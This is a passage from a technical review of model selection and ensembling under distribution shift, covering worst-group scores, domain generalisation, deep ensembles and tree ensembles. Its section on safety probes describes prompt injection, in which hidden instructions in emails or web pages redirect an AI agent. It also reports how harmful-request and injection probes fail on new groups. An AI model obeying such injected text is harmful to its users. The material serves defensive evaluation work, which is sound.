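The search algorithm does not seem to explain why the half-minimum score did worse than pooled accuracy. It found settings with higher half-minimum scores than random search did, and the half-minimum score also did worse under random search, by about 0.5 points on PACS and 0.4 on the reviews. A smaller budget was not the cause either, since each candidate received three training runs instead of one.

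After seeing these results, Zaveri reduced the weight on the minimum from a half to a quarter. The difference from pooled selection was then +0.310 points on PACS (−0.695 to +1.431) and −0.408 points on the reviews (−0.735 to −0.103). The gain on PACS came mainly from the sketches, and the new score beat pooled selection in only four of the ten repetitions.

### A rule fixed in advance

Zaveri developed the selection rule for the second study on two image datasets, VLCS and Office-Home, and fixed it before training or testing any model on two others, TerraIncognita and SVIRO. This was to avoid favouring a rule that worked only by luck. SVIRO contains computer-generated pictures of the back seats of ten car models. The rule kept the 16 of 64 settings with the highest pooled accuracy and chose among them by mean minus standard deviation, using leave-one-domain-out accuracies.

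Across the 14 unseen domains, the rule scored an average of 0.097 points higher than pooled selection (−0.685 to +0.960), with the two datasets weighted equally. It did better on five domains and worse on nine. On average, it gained 0.444 points on TerraIncognita and lost 0.251 points on SVIRO. Results for single domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points on one car model.

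Even the sign of the overall result depends on how the domains are weighted. If all 14 domains counted equally, the average would be −0.05 points, or about −0.28 without the camera location where the rule gained most.

In all 14 cases, the rule chose a setting with a better robustness score on the source domains than the setting with the highest pooled accuracy, but only five of the chosen settings did better on the unseen domain. Results seemed to be worse when the chosen setting ranked lower on pooled accuracy. Of the settings ranked second to eighth, five did better than the top-ranked setting on the unseen domain and three did worse, while all six ranked ninth to sixteenth did worse.

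Using a shorter shortlist, as this pattern might suggest, did not work either. Zaveri later compared nine alternatives to pooled selection on all four datasets, and the version with a shortlist of eight lost 0.371 points on average. Seven of the nine alternatives lost points on average, but every interval included zero. Choosing the best rule on three datasets and applying it to the fourth lost 0.425 points on average, so a rule's success on three datasets was a poor guide to its success on the fourth.

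### Good rankings and bad choices

For the two development datasets, Zaveri tested all 64 settings on each unseen domain. The table shows how closely each source score's ranking of the settings matched their ranking by accuracy on the unseen domains, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column gives the average regret, or how many points the chosen setting fell short of the best one in the pool.

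| Source score | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, Office-Home | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.06 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.16 |

Pooled accuracy had the lowest regret. The best setting beat the median setting by 2.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the domain, and choosing by pooled accuracy captured much of that gain. Mean minus standard deviation had less regret than the plain leave-one-domain-out mean, although it ranked the settings less accurately on both datasets. This can happen because regret depends only on the setting ranked first, and a score that separates poor settings from good ones can still put the best few in the wrong order.

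The training seed also had a large effect. Zaveri trained each chosen setting for TerraIncognita and SVIRO with five seeds, using the same five for the fixed rule and pooled selection. In 11 of the 14 domains, the fixed rule did better than pooled selection with some seeds and worse with others. The typical spread between seeds was 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO, many times the average effect of the rule.

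Zaveri suggests several possible explanations but does not claim to have distinguished between them. The source domains may not differ from each other in the same ways that they differ from the new domain, so a setting that transfers well from cartoons to paintings may transfer badly to sketches. Selecting by the lowest domain score, or penalising uneven scores across domains, is also sensitive to noise.

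Another possible explanation is that the leave-one-domain-out models had less training data, with two domains instead of three on TerraIncognita and eight instead of nine on SVIRO. If this were the main problem, the rule should have done better on SVIRO, where the loss of data was much smaller, but it did worse there. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because there are only two datasets and they differ in many other ways.

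All the study's image experiments used one pretrained network, with most of its layers fixed, and trained the rest for only 200 steps. The resulting models had balanced accuracies of only 20 to 31% on TerraIncognita, and longer training might change the ranking of settings. Zaveri also never tested the plain minimum alone. Both rules used accuracies on domains left out of training, whereas the simplest form of worst-group selection uses held-back examples from domains used in training. The results are therefore evidence against two reasonable rules similar to worst-group selection, but only indirect evidence against worst-group selection itself.

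### Scoring several weak groups

The plain minimum does appear in Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, who argue that it is a poor choice when the test data contain new groups. The worst group in the validation data will not be present in the test data, and the new worst group may be weak for different reasons. They propose a score that counts several weak groups, with less weight on each successive one. If $\ell_{(1)}$ is the loss on the worst group, $\ell_{(2)}$ on the second worst, and so on, the score for a candidate is

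$$D_k(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\ell_{(i)}(c)}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

and the developer chooses the candidate with the lowest score. The formula comes from research on search engines, where it gives most weight to the results at the top of the page. The first four weights are 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43.

In the hospital example, with error rates as the losses and all four hospitals counted, the scores are 59.7 for A, 28.3 for B and 28.5 for C. B still has the lowest score, but only narrowly, because C's lower error rates at the other hospitals almost make up for its higher error rate at Hospital 4. Because the weights fall very slowly when there are hundreds of groups, Liu and colleagues also tested a version that uses percentiles of the groups instead of single groups.

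They tested the scores on models that predict star ratings from the text of Amazon, IMDB and Yelp reviews. Each group was one reviewer, and no reviewer appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. For each dataset, they trained 16 candidate models, ranked them by each score on the validation reviewers, and compared that ranking with the ranking by worst-group accuracy on the test reviewers. The table gives the distance between the two rankings, so lower is better.

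| Validation score | Amazon | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 27.0 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Average over groups | 27.0 | 15.9 | 12.9 |
| Group at the 10th percentile | 23.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Ranking score, worst 10 percentiles | 20.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| Ranking score, worst 50 percentiles | 24.0 | 15.0 | 12.2 |

Two random orders of 16 models would typically be about 26 apart. On Amazon, then, neither worst-group accuracy nor average accuracy on the validation reviewers was useful for predicting which model would have the best worst-group accuracy on new reviewers. The ranking score over the worst 10 percentiles did better than worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

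Noise probably explains much of this, as the Amazon validation set has only 75 reviews from each of its 1,334 reviewers. Models also often tie on the minimum, because a reviewer's accuracy can only change in steps of 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues found that 37.5% of the models were tied on worst-group accuracy, but ties on the ranking score were rare.

The evidence for the new score is limited. The target was each model's accuracy on one test reviewer, which is as noisy as the validation minimum. The experiment measured how well whole rankings agreed, not how accurate the chosen model was, and Zaveri's results show that these can differ. The best number of percentiles varied between datasets, and a developer would have to choose it without seeing the test data. The results support smoothing the minimum when there are many small groups, but they provide little evidence about problems with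 three or four large domains.

### How much does selection leave unused?

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, measured how much accuracy a developer loses by choosing checkpoints without data from the new conditions. Their models used a phone's motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. In the cross-dataset setting, they trained models on five datasets and tested them on a sixth, with different people, phones and recording procedures. In the cross-position setting, the people and phones stayed the same, but they trained models on recordings from three positions on the body, such as the waist and thigh, and tested them on a fourth.

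Napoli and Borin tested training procedures that combined a special objective, a special starting point and a modified network. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100. They took the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy on the source domains and the oracle's choice, which is the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the unseen domain. They compared the two with each other and with standard training.

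In the cross-dataset setting, checkpoints chosen on source data beat standard training by 2.31 points and those chosen by the oracle beat it by 4.31, so source validation recovered about 53% of the oracle's gain. In the cross-position setting the gains were 2.00 and 7.61 points, so it recovered only 26%. For one network in the cross-dataset setting, the procedures seemed to lose about a point when source validation chose the checkpoints, but gained 2.8 points when the oracle did.

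A better selection rule could not recover all of this difference. The oracle benefits from chance because it picks the best of 100 checkpoints using the same data on which its accuracy is reported. If accuracy on the new domain varied randomly between checkpoints with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 independent checkpoints would be about 2.5 points above the average, and no rule based on the source data could identify it. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller. The study also did not test a worst-domain rule, so although there may be room for improvement, it does not show that such a rule would provide it.

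Properties of the model itself may provide some of the missing information. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained many image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on artificially damaged or disturbed versions of the images. They used each of many measures to choose one model from each of 26 pools, without looking at the damaged images. They wanted the model with the smallest gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on the damaged images. They scored each choice by normalised regret, which is 0 for the best model in the pool and 1 for the worst.

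| Measure used to choose | Mean normalised regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by parameter size | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
| Sensitivity to changes in the input | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
| Accuracy on undamaged validation images | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |
| Loss on undamaged validation images | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 |

Sharpness (how much the loss rises when the model's parameters change slightly) and input sensitivity had the lowest regret, but their intervals overlap with the one for ordinary validation accuracy, which did much better than a random choice. Validation loss, measured on the same images as accuracy, did no better than chance.

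A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. One with 70% accuracy on training data and 65% on damaged images has a smaller gap than one with 99% and 80%, but few developers would prefer it. This probably matters less here, because Nakai and colleagues included only models with a training loss so low that the models must have classified almost all the training images correctly. However, they chose that cut-off after the fact, and some of their other findings changed without it. The measures don't require group labels, so they could supplement worst-group selection, but the study did not test the combination.

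### When every candidate scores close to 100%

The rules discussed so far only work if candidates score differently on familiar data. If every candidate scores almost 100% on every group, their worst-group scores are almost the same, and so are their means. This often happens with probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Developers use probes to detect harmful requests or attacks because they require little extra compute, since the language model computes the activations anyway.

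Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious requests from harmless ones on seven language models, using two different sets of malicious requests. All 14 probes scored between 98.8% and 100% on held-back data from the same sources, but they recognised only between 0% and 30.5% of the malicious requests in HarmBench, which was absent from training. One probe that recognised none of them had scored 99.4% on the held-back data. A developer could not have predicted these failures from the held-back scores, which differed by only about one point.

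Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having a language model make malicious requests harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these as harmless. When they had the same harmless content paraphrased in a different form, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%. The probes had relied heavily on phrasing that consistently accompanied malicious content in the original data. The rewritten requests form a new group in which that phrasing accompanies harmless content, and testing on them exposed a weakness that no division of the original data by source would have shown.

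Kale and Vishwanath (2026) built such groups systematically in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page, and an AI agent that reads the text may follow them instead of its user's request. A probe can flag suspicious text for a slower second check. In the standard evaluation, the harmless examples come from other moments in the attacked conversations, so they differ from the attacks in length and in position in the conversation. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length, and nothing from the language model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

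The researchers therefore constructed three harmless groups for comparison with each attack:

- A **clean twin** is the same moment in the same task, without the injected text.
- A **look-alike** has the same formatting as the attack but contains a harmless notice.
- A **harmless instruction** addresses a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

One study compared three probes on six language models. The first was trained in the usual way, the second used a different classifier on the same training data, and the third used that second classifier with clean twins and look-alikes added to the training data. All three had an AUROC close to 1.00 on the standard test in familiar applications. When the test compared attacks with their clean twins, the AUROCs were 0.87, 0.92 and 0.98, respectively.

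The next table treats the cases as groups and shows each probe's accuracy, in per cent, at its default threshold. It includes plain-text attacks, which have no special formatting and which a probe should flag. The figures are medians over the six language models, and the last column gives the lowest of the four.

| Applications and probe | Plain-text attacks | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Worst group |
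|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: usual recipe | 98 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Familiar: different classifier | 97 | 41 | 5 | 19 | 5 |
| Familiar: with added data | 96 | 83 | 89 | 67 | 67 |
| New: usual recipe | 95 | 30 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| New: different classifier | 89 | 61 | 19 | 42 | 19 |
| New: with added data | 58 | 94 | 90 | 85 | 58 |

With these groups, worst-group selection favours the probe with added data by more than 60 points in familiar applications, and that probe also has the best worst-group score in applications absent from training. But its weakest group changes from harmless instructions, which it wrongly flags, to plain-text attacks, 42% of which it misses in the new applications. A developer who saw only the familiar results would have worried about false alarms and not expected detection to fall.

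Much of that fall comes from the threshold, because this probe gives lower scores overall in new applications. When the researchers set the threshold so that each probe flagged 1% of normal traffic in the new application, the probe with added data stopped 74% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 87% for the usual recipe. With a threshold based on the training applications, the probe with added data stopped 82% and the usual recipe 80%. So which probe does better in new conditions depends on how the developer sets the threshold, and the large difference in worst-group scores at the default threshold overstates the advantage of the added data.

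Sometimes the missing group is easy to name but expensive to include. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They validated the probes only on short prompts but tested them on long ones as well. One type of probe missed 10% of these requests in short prompts and 88% in long prompts. A redesigned type missed 9% in short prompts and 3% in long ones. A developer comparing the two types on short prompts would have had almost no reason to prefer the redesigned one, whichever selection rule they used.

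Kramár and colleagues also trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. This typically reduced the weighted test error by only 0.003 compared with the median seed. The difference between the simplest design and the best one was 0.039, 13 times as large. For many designs, another seed would have done much better on the test data, and the researchers suggest that a better mix of validation data might help to find it.

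## Does averaging many models work better than choosing one?

A developer who has trained many classifiers can average their predictions in an ensemble instead of choosing one. The ensemble usually does better than a typical member on weak groups and under new conditions, and averaging needs no group labels. But it cannot correct mistakes that most members share, and a single member may do better than the ensemble if the developer has the data to identify it.

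### What a vote does to each group

Suppose 11 models vote on whether each X-ray shows pneumonia, and their errors are independent. If each model is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$V(p) = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} p^k (1-p)^{11-k}.$$

If each model is right 60% of the time on one group and 40% on another, the vote is right about 75% of the time on the first group and about 25% on the second. Voting therefore widens the accuracy gap between the groups from 20 points to 51.

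Real models share many of their errors, which shrinks both effects. Suppose all 11 models give the same answer on half of the images and err independently on the other half. The vote then raises an accuracy of 60% to only 68%, and lowers one of 40% to only 32%. If the models give the same answer on 80% of the images, the figures are 63% and 37%.

A weak group can also gain from voting, because some of its images are harder than others. If each model is right 70% of the time on half of the group's images and 10% of the time on the other half, its accuracy on the group is 40%. The vote is right on 92% of the easier images and almost none of the harder ones, so accuracy rises to 46%. With more voters, it approaches 50%, the share of images that each model is more likely to get right than wrong. With many classes, the right answer can also win with much less than half of the votes if the wrong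 votes are spread over several classes.

A majority vote of the three hospital models, A, B and C, is less accurate at its weakest hospital than B alone is at its own. The table shows the accuracy of the vote and of B in per cent. In the last row, the models' errors overlap completely, meaning that whenever one model is wrong, every model with lower accuracy at that hospital is wrong too.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Pooled accuracy |
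|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 93 | 92 | 90 | 85 | 92.1 |
| Vote, independent errors | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 82.5 | 98.3 |
| Vote, overlapping errors | 94 | 94 | 90 | 80 | 92.9 |

The vote has higher pooled accuracy than B in both cases, but lower accuracy at Hospital 4, where A does no better than chance. The comparison assumes that the developer has enough data from Hospital 4 to recognise B as the best model there.

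### Which groups gain in practice

Most of the research concerns deep ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of several neural networks that differ only in their random seeds. In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) found that these ensembles helped the weakest classes most. With 20 networks of the same design, average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, rose from 73.6% to 78.2%. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 59.1% on the ten classes where a single network did worst, and from 92.0% to 94.2% on the ten where it did best.

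This contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Ko and colleagues identified the weakest classes from one network's results, and that network's low accuracy on them was partly bad luck. However, chance does not explain why accuracy on these classes kept rising as the ensemble grew towards 50 members, while average accuracy levelled off after four or five.

The weak groups gained more because the networks disagreed more about them. Two of the networks gave different answers on about 40% of images from the weakest classes and 8% of images from the strongest. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the networks make.

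On CelebA, averaging raised accuracy on blond men from 9.4% for a single network to 21.8%. If the members had made errors independently, majority voting would have pushed such a low accuracy towards zero. If 9.4% were typical of the members, no pattern of votes could have raised accuracy above 19%, because a majority needs at least half of the members to be right. Either the single network was worse than most of the others, or averaging probabilities did better than counting votes could, because a few confident correct predictions outweighed many less confident wrong ones.

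Averaging can raise accuracy for every group and still widen the gaps between them. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained networks to judge from a photograph whether a person was at least 40 years old. Averaging ten networks raised accuracy from 79.0% to 81.2%. The true positive rate (the share of positive cases that a model identifies) rose for men but not for women, so the difference between them grew from 14.8 to 16.5 points. Accuracy still rose for both groups because false positives fell for both, and more for women. The difference in true positive rate grew by a similar amount on photographs from another source.

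Schweighofer and colleagues also traced these uneven gains to disagreement between models. In one experiment, each input joined two pictures of clothing. One group had the same picture twice, while the second had two different pictures of the same type of garment, so different networks could rely on different pictures. Averaging improved results only for the second group. A developer who can identify a weak group can therefore check, without class labels, how often the models disagree on it. If they nearly always agree, averaging will not help that group.

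### Fifty networks that differ only in their seeds

D'Amour and colleagues directly compared averaging models with picking the best one. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from one pretrained checkpoint, varying only the initialisation and seed of the fine-tuning. They then ran stress tests, which measure accuracy on inputs that differ from the training data in a specific way. Some used ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage, and another used ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

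| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | BiT: mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelate | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

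The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes.

Medical models varied in a similar way. Ten classifiers of eye disease had similar results on the standard test but differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Ten classifiers of skin conditions differed more in their accuracy on some skin types than in their overall accuracy. This variation seemed larger than chance would produce for only one of the four skin types tested, which is weak evidence.

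The researchers then averaged the predictions of up to 50 copies of ResNet-50 and compared the result with the best single copy on each test. Averaging more copies gave better results, and on ordinary images the average of relatively few copies beat the best one. The stress tests required more copies, especially where the copies varied more. On pixelated images, even the average of all 50 did worse than the best copy.

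The spread in accuracy among the copies explains much of this pattern. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of 50 copies should be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. On ordinary images, that lead is only a quarter of a percentage point, which a small ensemble can easily exceed. On pixelated images, it is about five points, which would put the best copy at around 25%.

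However, a developer could find that copy only by testing the copies on the pixelated images. Accuracy on ordinary images had no clear correlation with accuracy on any of the damaged ones, so a developer who had only ordinary images would be choosing almost at random, with an expected accuracy of 19.7% on pixelated images. Accuracy on one kind of damage was also a poor guide to accuracy on another, so the best copy for pixelated images could easily be mediocre on blurred ones. A developer who expects pixelated images can use them as a validation group and choose the copy that does best on it, but one who doesn't know what to expect is better off with the average.

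D'Amour and colleagues nevertheless favour choosing one model when the developer can state what the application requires. They argue that averaging should only help on familiar data, where all the candidate models are good, but that under new conditions some candidates are bad and the average includes them. They note that a developer could also average only the models that meet the requirements.

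### When members follow a misleading cue

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows how the benefit of averaging depends on whether the models all follow the same cue. Hidayat placed handwritten digits on photographs. During training, each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so a network could identify the digit from the background alone. One test paired the same backgrounds with the wrong digits, and another used new backgrounds. The table compares the accuracy (%) of a single small network with that of an ensemble of eight.

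| Test | Backgrounds per digit | One network | Eight networks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched backgrounds | 4 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 4.6 |
| Mismatched backgrounds | 8 | 71.3 | 88.4 | 17.1 |
| New backgrounds | 4 | 45.7 | 67.6 | 21.9 |

Averaging helped most at an intermediate number of backgrounds, eight per digit on the mismatched test and four on the test with new backgrounds. With very few backgrounds, nearly every network memorised them and made the same mistakes on the mismatched test. With 32 or more, a single network already scored above 91% on that test, so averaging could add little. Between these extremes, the backgrounds a network relied on probably depended on its seed, so averaging partly cancelled the errors. With eight backgrounds per digit, the ensemble followed the background on 16.3% of mismatched images, compared with 26.9% for a single network. Most of the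 gain in accuracy came from adding the second network.

The 95% interval for the 17.1-point gain is 8.4 to 26.8 points. The result also depends on the training loss, which was squared error for these networks. With cross-entropy, a more common loss for classification, accuracy on the same test was about 38% for a single network and 37% for eight, and the largest gain at any number of backgrounds was 5.3 points. Changing the loss therefore made more difference than adding seven networks. The cue was also perfectly reliable in training, which is rare in practice, and Hidayat did not test natural datasets.

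### Do ensembles add any robustness of their own?

Ensembles usually beat their members on shifted data, but they also beat them on familiar data. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether the gain on shifted data is larger than the gain on familiar data would predict. They used the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues had found between accuracy on familiar (in-distribution) data and accuracy on shifted (out-of-distribution) data. A model has "effective robustness" if it does better on shifted data than this relationship predicts from its accuracy on familiar data.

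The researchers built ensembles from four copies of each of 13 network designs, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and compared them with more than 200 single models. The ensembles lay on the same line as the single models, and when the researchers fitted a separate line to each group, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. Ensembles that mixed different designs did not rise above the line either.

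A single wide network also matched an ensemble of four narrower ones, with almost the same average error in predicted probabilities on both familiar images and a newly collected test set. The two improved on a single narrow network for mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on new data. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensembling is a convenient way to get a better model, but they know of only practical reasons to prefer it to a suitable single model.

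Later theory supports this for one simple kind of network. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied random feature regressors, in which training adjusts only the last layer. When each member has enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of parameters. When members are too small to fit the data perfectly, ensembling typically acts as regularisation and improves predictions on new examples.

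Other recent papers still report that ensembles are more accurate than their single members. On the most severely damaged CIFAR-10 images, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports 57.5% accuracy for a deep ensemble and 55.8% for one network. On damaged ImageNet images, *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) reports 57.1% for an ensemble and 53.5% for one network, averaged over five levels of damage. These gains are consistent with the results of Abe and colleagues, who compare an ensemble with a single model of equal ordinary accuracy rather than with one of its own members.

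Ensembles of simpler models may behave differently. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites experiments on two-dimensional datasets in which random forests, which average many decision trees, consistently lost less performance under shift than single models. Abe and colleagues had warned that their conclusions might not apply to forests or boosted trees, because they studied only networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly.

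The debate also leaves out the kind of shift for which worst-group selection is most useful. Abe and colleagues tested shifts in which ordinary accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy well. In the Delft experiment, a single network already did well on familiar data, so better ordinary accuracy is unlikely to explain a gain of 17 points. A larger single model could still compete in that experiment. With 16 backgrounds per digit, one large network scored 25 points higher (95% interval, 7 to 43) than two smaller ones with nearly the same total number of parameters. But with eight backgrounds, that large network scored only 27% on mismatched images, compared with 71% for the smallest network.

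Simple schemes that give better models more weight may not improve on a plain average. When Schweighofer and colleagues chose the weights on validation data, the resulting ensembles varied widely, and on average their performance and fairness fell between those of the equal-weight ensemble and the single models. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) argues that the gains from existing ways of combining models depend on the data distribution, because developers tune the weights and selection rules on limited data. It proposes a weighting designed to perform well when the distribution shifts, and reports its largest advantages under severe shifts.

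### Classifiers that are already ensembles

Many of the best classifiers for data in tables, such as medical or financial records, are ensembles of decision trees. A random forest trains its trees separately and averages them. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared tree ensembles with neural networks trained for robustness and with methods designed for fairness. It tested more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets, each with four groups defined by two attributes, such as race and sex.

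Tree ensembles matched or beat the other methods on worst-group accuracy, although their training did not take groups into account. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, a popular boosting program, had significantly higher overall and worst-group accuracy than the robust networks. On two datasets, another method had a higher worst-group accuracy than any tree ensemble, but neither difference was statistically significant.

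The selection rule also mattered much less for tree ensembles. Gardner and colleagues chose configurations either by overall accuracy or by CVaR, the average loss on the worst examples. The chosen tree ensembles had similar worst-group accuracy under both rules. Some of the robust networks, including those trained with Group DRO, had significantly lower worst-group accuracy when chosen by CVaR. Zhai and colleagues had found a similar sensitivity in robust networks trained on CelebA.

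This suggests that a developer who uses boosted trees has less to gain from worst-group selection. Each candidate already combines many trees, so the quirks of any one tree have little effect on its score. Overall and worst-group accuracy also rose together, with a median correlation of 0.87 across all datasets and model types, so the most accurate configuration will usually be a good choice for the worst group too. But that correlation covers a wide range of configurations and may be much weaker among the few best. The study also did not directly compare selection by overall accuracy with selection by worst-group accuracy.

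For developers who want to use group labels with trees, selecting a model by its worst group is one of the simpler options, because methods such as Group DRO train a model through small continuous adjustments, which standard tree ensembles don't allow. Each forest or boosted model should be scored as a whole. Each tree in a boosted model corrects the errors of the trees before it, so its accuracy on its own means little.

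These results do not show that ensembling is why trees are robust. Gardner and colleagues suggest that trees may suit this kind of data, but they do not establish the cause. They also tested on familiar groups, so the results apply to changes in the mix of groups, not to new hospitals or regions.

### What each approach costs

Suppose a developer wants to make use of ten networks of the same size.

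| Approach | Training runs | Networks run per prediction | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by pooled accuracy | 10 | 1 | None |
| Choose by worst-group accuracy | 10 | 1 | On validation data |
| Average all ten | 10 | 10 | None |

Averaging therefore needs no more training than choosing one model from the same pool. However, its memory use and prediction time grow in proportion to the number of models averaged, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains. The paper cites earlier experiments in which five models were already much better than one and using more than ten added little. Ko and colleagues' results suggest that a developer concerned about the weakest groups may want more.

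Running several copies of a large pretrained model can take too much compute, and *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that copies fine-tuned from the same checkpoint tend to be too similar for averaging to help much. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, pairs of fine-tuned BiT networks gave different predictions on only 6% of ordinary images, compared with 16% for pairs of ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch.

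Some methods imitate an ensemble within one network. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found that BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their parameters, behaved more like a single model than an ensemble. Hydra Ensembles, which builds its members by removing different parts of one network, averaged 56.5% on damaged ImageNet images, close to the full ensemble's 57.1%. Another option is to average several networks' parameters instead of their predictions, which leaves only one network to run.

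Tree ensembles avoid most of this computation. On the largest dataset in Gardner and colleagues' study, about 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a CPU, or roughly seven seconds each. Searching 3,250 configurations of one robust training method took 58 days of GPU time, or about 26 minutes each.

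## Should fragile models be left out of an ensemble?

Leaving a weak model out of an ensemble tends to help when it makes the same mistakes as the other members, and to hurt when it would have corrected theirs. In experiments, dropping the members that look worst on familiar data has often done no better than keeping every member. Correcting the weak members or giving them less weight looks more promising, though the gains vary and most of the evidence comes from known groups.

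The argument for screening is that a plain average includes every model that fails under new conditions. In the earlier example of a floor rule, only 45% of the models that passed were robust when half of the fragile models passed. If those fragile models all followed the same misleading cue, they would still win a majority vote. If only 10% of the fragile models passed, the robust models would win. Screening can therefore make little difference to an ensemble until it removes enough fragile models to change the majority, at which point the difference can be very large.

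### What a weak member contributes

A floor rule applies to each model separately, but the accuracy of a vote also depends on which mistakes the models share. In the hospital example, a floor of 75% excludes model A, which is right on 98% of images at Hospital 1 and 50% at Hospital 4. Suppose the three models' errors are independent at Hospital 1. At Hospital 4, which has 100 images, C is wrong on 20, and A is wrong on the same 20 and 30 more. B is wrong on 15 images. All three models are wrong on five of these, only A and B are wrong on another five, and only B is wrong on the remaining five.

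The table shows the percentage accuracy of several ensembles. When only B and C vote and they disagree, the tie-break is right half the time. Model D, from the first section, scores 95% at Hospital 1 and 85% at Hospital 4.

| Ensemble | Hospital 1 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 99.3 | 75.0 |
| B and C | 93.5 | 82.5 |
| B, C and D, with D's errors independent | 99.0 | 91.3 |
| B, C and D, with D repeating B's errors | 94.9 | 85.0 |

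Dropping A raises accuracy at Hospital 4 by 7.5 points, because A and C had been outvoting B on images where B was right. But it lowers accuracy at Hospital 1 by 5.8 points, because A's vote no longer decides cases where the other models disagree. Hospital 1 supplies 12 times as many images, so the ensemble gets about 70 more images wrong there and seven or eight more right at Hospital 4.

A replacement can recover most of the loss, but only if it makes different mistakes. D passes the floor in both of the last two rows. If its errors are independent, the ensemble is better at Hospital 4 and almost as good at Hospital 1, but if it makes the same errors as B, the ensemble is hardly better than B or D alone. A developer with a large pool can therefore screen more strictly than one with three models, provided that the models that pass do not all fail on the same images.

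### Correcting members instead of dropping them

In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) keep every member of the ensemble but apply a minimum recall to each one, separately for each group. Recall is the share of patients with a disease whom a model identifies. They work with medical images, where some groups have very few examples of a disease.

The ensemble has 21 members, which share one pretrained image network and have separate final layers. Each member trains on a different part of the data and learns to predict both the disease and the patient's group. The procedure then combines these two outputs, using the data held back from that member to choose weights that maximise accuracy while keeping recall in every group above the floor. The members vote on each new image, and nobody has to supply the patient's group because the model estimates it from the image.

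A floor that every member meets does not automatically carry over to the vote. Suppose three members each miss four of ten patients. If their 12 misses fall in pairs on six patients, the vote misses all six, so its recall is 40% although each member's is 60%. Rystrøm and colleagues rule this out with a condition called competence. Let $W$ be the share of members that miss a given patient. An ensemble is competent on a group if, among that group's patients with the disease,

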